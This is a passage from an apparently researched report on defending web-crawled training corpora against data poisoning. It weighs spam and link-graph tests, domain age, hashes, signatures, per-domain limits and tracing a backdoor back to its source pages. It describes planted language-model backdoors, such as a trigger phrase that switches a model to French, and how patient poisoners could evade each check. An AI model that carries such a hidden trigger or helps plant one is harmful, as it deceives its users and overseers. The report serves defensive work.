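Common Crawl needs to recognise spam for a different reason, which is to keep its crawler from getting stuck. A site that sends a crawler 1,000 links to invented hostnames, each of which does the same, produces a billion pages after three steps. Nagel describes a simple test for this in the 2023 slides. Low-ranking domains with too many subdomains or outgoing links are suspicious, and one way to measure that is

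suspicion = r × n

where *r* is the domain's harmonic centrality rank (1 is best) and *n* is the number of its known subdomains. The first two rows come from the 2021 graph, and the third is an invented ordinary site.

| Domain | Rank | Subdomains | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most suspicious domain in the graph | 33.8 million | 993,576 | 33.6 trillion |
| blogspot.com | 24 | 5.2 million | 124 million |
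| A small new site | 60 million | 2 | 120 million |

Blogspot has five times as many subdomains as the spam domain, but its excellent rank keeps its score low. After using the test to find a few members of a spam cluster, Common Crawl can find the others by looking for a strongly connected group, in which a chain of links leads from every domain to every other.

Nagel says such rules work with little supervision, which matters because spam clusters change too quickly for anyone to collect training examples. The slides give no detection or false-positive rate. In the table, the small new site scores 280,000 times lower than the spam domain and about the same as Blogspot, which shows the method's limits against poisoning. The rule finds sites built to multiply links, and someone who wants to get a few hundred articles into a corpus has no reason to build one. For the same reason, it would rarely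 flag a hijacked site or an expired domain with a new owner.

### Links and unreliable news

Links can also indicate whether a news site is reliable. Carragher and colleagues collected 3,211 news domains with reliability labels and bought data on their links from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Reliable sites had slightly more links from universities and governments, and unreliable sites tended to cluster together. On a separate, widely used test set of 137 domains, their classifier reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sites that are unreliable, with recall, the share of unreliable sites that the classifier flags.

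The figure is much less impressive for a whole crawl, because deliberate poisoners are presumably very rare, whereas more than half of the 137 test domains were unreliable. If one domain in 1,000 is bad, a classifier that catches 96% of the bad domains and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones would flag 960 bad domains and 39,960 good ones in a crawl of a million. Only 2.3% of the flagged domains would be bad.

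To remove dead domains, the researchers also left out sites with fewer than 10,000 incoming links. This worked quite well, but it means that nobody has tested the method on new or small sites. The method has an advantage for smaller languages because it doesn't use the text, so it doesn't need a classifier trained in each language.

In a companion study, *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) tried to lower the search rankings of unreliable sites without labelling them. They looked for link schemes, which are domains that embed huge numbers of low-quality links to raise other sites' rankings, and recalculated the rankings without those domains.

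| Effect of removing link schemes | Unreliable news | Reliable news |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted search traffic, small graph | −35% | −11% |
| Predicted search ranking, small graph | −27% | −8% |
| PageRank, graph of 93.9 million domains | −10% | −2% |

The traffic figures are predictions from a statistical model, because no search engine made the change. The predicted effect is in the right direction but small at web scale. A domain that lost a tenth of its score would probably still get most of its pages crawled, because Common Crawl spreads its page limits over a logarithmic scale. The method also works only on sites that gained from link schemes, so it would not affect an open publisher with a few links from real sites.

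AI laboratories probably have better reputation data than academics do. But Meta has not published the ranking it used to drop harmful domains from Llama 3's data, so outsiders cannot check how the ranking treats small sites.

### Domain age and ownership

Registration records show when someone registered a domain, and Common Crawl's index shows when CCBot first captured it. A corpus builder could discard every capture from a domain's first year.

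The rule would catch a publisher in a hurry, but a patient one would pay to keep the domains for a second year. That adds about $830 for the 64 domains in the middle estimate above. The rule would also exclude the first year of text from honest sites, including new sites' early coverage of new topics.

Ownership history is more useful against expired domains. If a .com name lapses completely and someone registers it again, the registry gives it a new creation date, which a builder can compare with the capture dates in the index. Captures from 2015 on a domain created in 2024 must come from an earlier owner, so the builder can keep the old pages and treat the later ones as coming from a new site. If the name changes hands before that point, through an auction or a private sale, the creation date stays the same and the comparison doesn't reveal the change. Changes of name server or registrant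 may still reveal it, but privacy services hide many registrants, and builders would usually have to buy the historical records.

Resetting a domain's reputation score when ownership changes would stop a buyer from inheriting the previous owner's standing. It would not detect a hijacked site, which passes every age and ownership test because its owner has not changed.

### Content hashes

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues proposed that the makers of datasets distributed as lists of web addresses publish a SHA-256 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each item. The user's software recomputes the hash after downloading each item and discards any item that doesn't match.

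A strict hash check rejects every changed image, including those with harmless edits. Carlini and colleagues compared their copies of the original 2018 CC-3M images with what the same addresses served in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.1 million were identical. The other 1.8 million, 62% of those still online, had changed, mostly through harmless resizing, re-encoding or similar edits, so a strict check would discard them. A looser hash that tolerates small edits would keep more, but an attacker could craft an image to match it.

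Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

Text corpora such as FineWeb distribute the text itself, so they don't need hashes to detect later changes to a page. For a corpus that only lists Common Crawl captures, the archive already stores a SHA-1 hash with each one. But a hash shows only that a page hasn't changed since it was indexed. If CCBot captured the page after the poison went up, the poisoned page has a valid hash. Hashes therefore help with expired domains and hijacked sites only when the change comes after indexing, and they don't help with a new site that was poisoned from the start.

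### A delay between capture and use

Delaying a snapshot works well on sites with active moderators. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and then applied its trusted editors' corrections, the share of malicious edits caught would rise from 50% (after five minutes) to 90%, leaving a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. Capturing articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from malicious edits, because editors take about 2.5 hours on average to notice one. They expect both measures to be less effective for articles with little activity and for languages with few moderators.

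Carlini and colleagues say that Common Crawl has no trusted original copy and no curator who could detect malicious edits, and that ordinary pages change too much for a change to be a sign of tampering. They conclude that any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

A delay before using a crawl can still help a builder who rechecks the pages. List maintainers may have identified a bad domain by then, so the builder should run the newest blocklist over the old crawl. The owner of a hijacked site may also have found and deleted the added text. If a page's main text changes in one crawl and changes back in the next, the middle version is suspect. CCBot has visited most of the addresses in a crawl before, so there is usually an earlier version to compare. The comparison should use the extracted text, because a new advertisement or date changes the hash of the whole page.

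Waiting leaves the model knowing less about recent events. It also does little against a new site, because the site's pages never had a harmless version and probably nobody is reading them.

### Signed credentials

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes an open standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of how a file was made. A camera, an editing program or a publisher attaches the record and signs it with a certificate, and any later change to the file shows up as a mismatch.

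Provenance signatures are currently poorly suited to web text. Publishers attach them mainly to images, video and audio, and CCBot doesn't store a page's images. Extracting plain text from the HTML would also discard any signature on the page, so a corpus builder would have to check it in the raw capture first.

A signature identifies the signer and shows that nobody has altered the content since signing. It doesn't show that the content is true, and an attacker who owns a new site can sign poisoned text. Signatures would be most useful against hijacking. If a newspaper normally signs its articles and an intruder adds one without the signing key, the missing signature is a warning sign. This works only if the newspaper signs everything and the corpus builder knows that it does. Builders who rejected all unsigned text would lose nearly the whole web.

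### Limits per domain and per cluster

Corpus builders can limit how many documents they take from any one domain without judging whether that domain is trustworthy. The limit applies to a newspaper's hijacked site as much as to a new site.

A limit on documents per domain works best against publishers who put many pages on few domains. The spam domains of October 2017 averaged 800 captured pages each. At Dolma 3's 14% retention rate for English pages, each would supply about 112 documents, and a limit of ten would remove 91% of them. The limit must cover the whole corpus, because otherwise each crawl could add up to ten more documents from the same domain.

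The per-domain limit would hardly affect a publisher with many small sites. In the middle estimate, CCBot captures 62 pages from each of 64 domains, and about nine documents per domain reach the corpus, so a limit of ten would have no effect. A limit of four would raise the number of domains needed to about 140, which would cost roughly $1,800 a year.

Stricter per-domain limits quickly discard too much text. FineWeb kept roughly 220 million documents from a typical 2025 crawl of about 38 million domains, so a limit of one document per domain would remove at least 83% of those documents. Blogging platforms would lose an even larger share, but builders can reduce that loss by counting each blog separately. The Public Suffix List, a community-maintained list of domains under which unrelated people publish, helps them do this.

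To limit a group of related domains, a builder first has to find the group. The archive's free data can help, since each capture records the server's network address (Nagel's slides include an example) and the web graph shows which domains link to each other. Registration records add dates and sometimes names.

Each of these signals also links unrelated, legitimate sites. Thousands of small businesses can share one cheap server, and Cloudflare puts unrelated sites behind the same IP addresses. Requiring two signals, such as a shared server and registration in the same week, would give fewer false alarms than relying on one, but no published study has measured how many fewer.

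### Tracing a behaviour back to its pages

If a poisoned model is caught misbehaving, the builder can work backwards:

1. Find the phrase that sets off the behaviour, or the subject on which the model is biased.
2. Search the corpus for documents that contain it.
3. Look up the address and crawl date of each one.
4. Check everything else from the same domains, servers and link clusters.
5. Remove all of it and retrain, or train the existing model against the behaviour.

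Suppose users report that a model switches to French after the phrase "Plumwick Day". A search of the corpus might find the phrase in 250 documents on 60 domains, and CCBot might have first captured nearly all of those domains in the same three months. An ordinary holiday would appear on older sites too. The stored hashes would show whether any other site carries exact copies of those pages.

The search takes little compute compared with retraining, which would repeat most of the original training run. Training against the behaviour also takes much less compute than retraining, and it nearly removed the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia. This requires knowing which behaviour to correct, and a builder who is tracing it already knows.

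Tracing works equally well for new, expired and hijacked sources, but only if the builder kept every document's web address, including for documents that a model later rewrote. Carlini and colleagues suggest going further with a public log of each dataset's contents, modelled on certificate transparency, a system of public logs of websites' security certificates. The log would also show whether a dataset's maintainer had given different users different versions.

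The first step, noticing the behaviour, is difficult because a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. The documents may also look harmless. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the lists of numbers that taught a model to answer in German contained no German, so a search for German text would have missed them.

### What stricter filtering costs small sites

Existing filters already remove some groups' writing more than others'. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that C4's "bad words" rule had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also found that the rule removed harmless pages about law and medicine.

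Partly for this reason, the RefinedWeb team identified adult sites by their URLs rather than their text. They also cited evidence that content classifiers tend to remove too much text from minorities.

Dropping the word list does not necessarily make a corpus worse. Gowtham and colleagues left it out and deleted bad lines instead of whole documents, which raised their yield from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens and gave slightly better test scores. They made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from dropping the word list.

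Filtering pages by source rather than by wording puts certain site owners at a disadvantage. A rank cut-off most affects sites in small languages, because fewer other sites link to them. An age limit affects new sites, and a limit per server affects people who can afford only shared hosting. Even a rule with a good purpose can have this effect. To respect European copyright opt-outs, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) discarded web pages from any site that refused CCBot and also from any site without a robots.txt file, which many hobbyists have never heard of.

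These losses affect security as well as fairness. If a corpus has few pages in a language, removing half of them doubles the share made up by any poisoned pages that remain. A poorly designed filter could therefore make the model more vulnerable to attacks that depend on the share of poisoned pages rather than their number.

Sampling less from unfamiliar domains is less drastic than discarding them. If the builder gives them a tenth of the normal weight, the middle publisher needs about 640 domains instead of 64, which raises the yearly cost from $830 to $8,300. Honest small sites also lose nine tenths of their influence, but the loss is random, so no dialect, region or subject disappears completely. Builders could also focus human review on unfamiliar domains that suddenly supply many documents about the same rare phrase.

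The table compares the checks. "Expired" means an expired domain under a new owner.

| Check | Cases it covers | Cases it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Known adult, malware and propaganda sites | New sites; most expired and hijacked ones | Correcting wrong entries |
| Link-graph rank | Most new sites | Expired domains with old links; hijacked sites | Nearly all honest new sites |
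| Link-spam rule | Sites with huge numbers of subdomains or links | Ordinary-looking new, expired and hijacked sites | Low; false-positive rate unpublished |
| Link-based news classifier | Established unreliable news sites | Small and new sites, which nobody has tested | Commercial data; many false alarms |
| Domain age | New sites in a hurry | Patient publishers; hijacked sites | A year of text from every new site |
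| Ownership history | Expired domains that someone registered afresh | Private sales; new and hijacked sites | Buying historical records |
| Content hashes | Expired and hijacked sites that change after indexing | Anything poisoned before indexing | 62% of surviving images in one test |
| Delay with a second look | Hijacked sites that the owner repairs; domains listed in the meantime | New sites that nobody reports | Less recent knowledge |
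| Signed credentials | Unsigned additions to a site that always signs | New and expired sites, whose owners can sign | Little web text has them |
| Limit per domain | Many pages on one domain, whether new, expired or hijacked | Many domains with few pages each | Text from large honest sites |
| Limit per cluster | Related domains that share servers or links | Domains with no visible connection | Unrelated sites on shared hosting |
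| Tracing | Any source, once someone notices the behaviour | Triggers that nobody has found | Retraining or corrective training |
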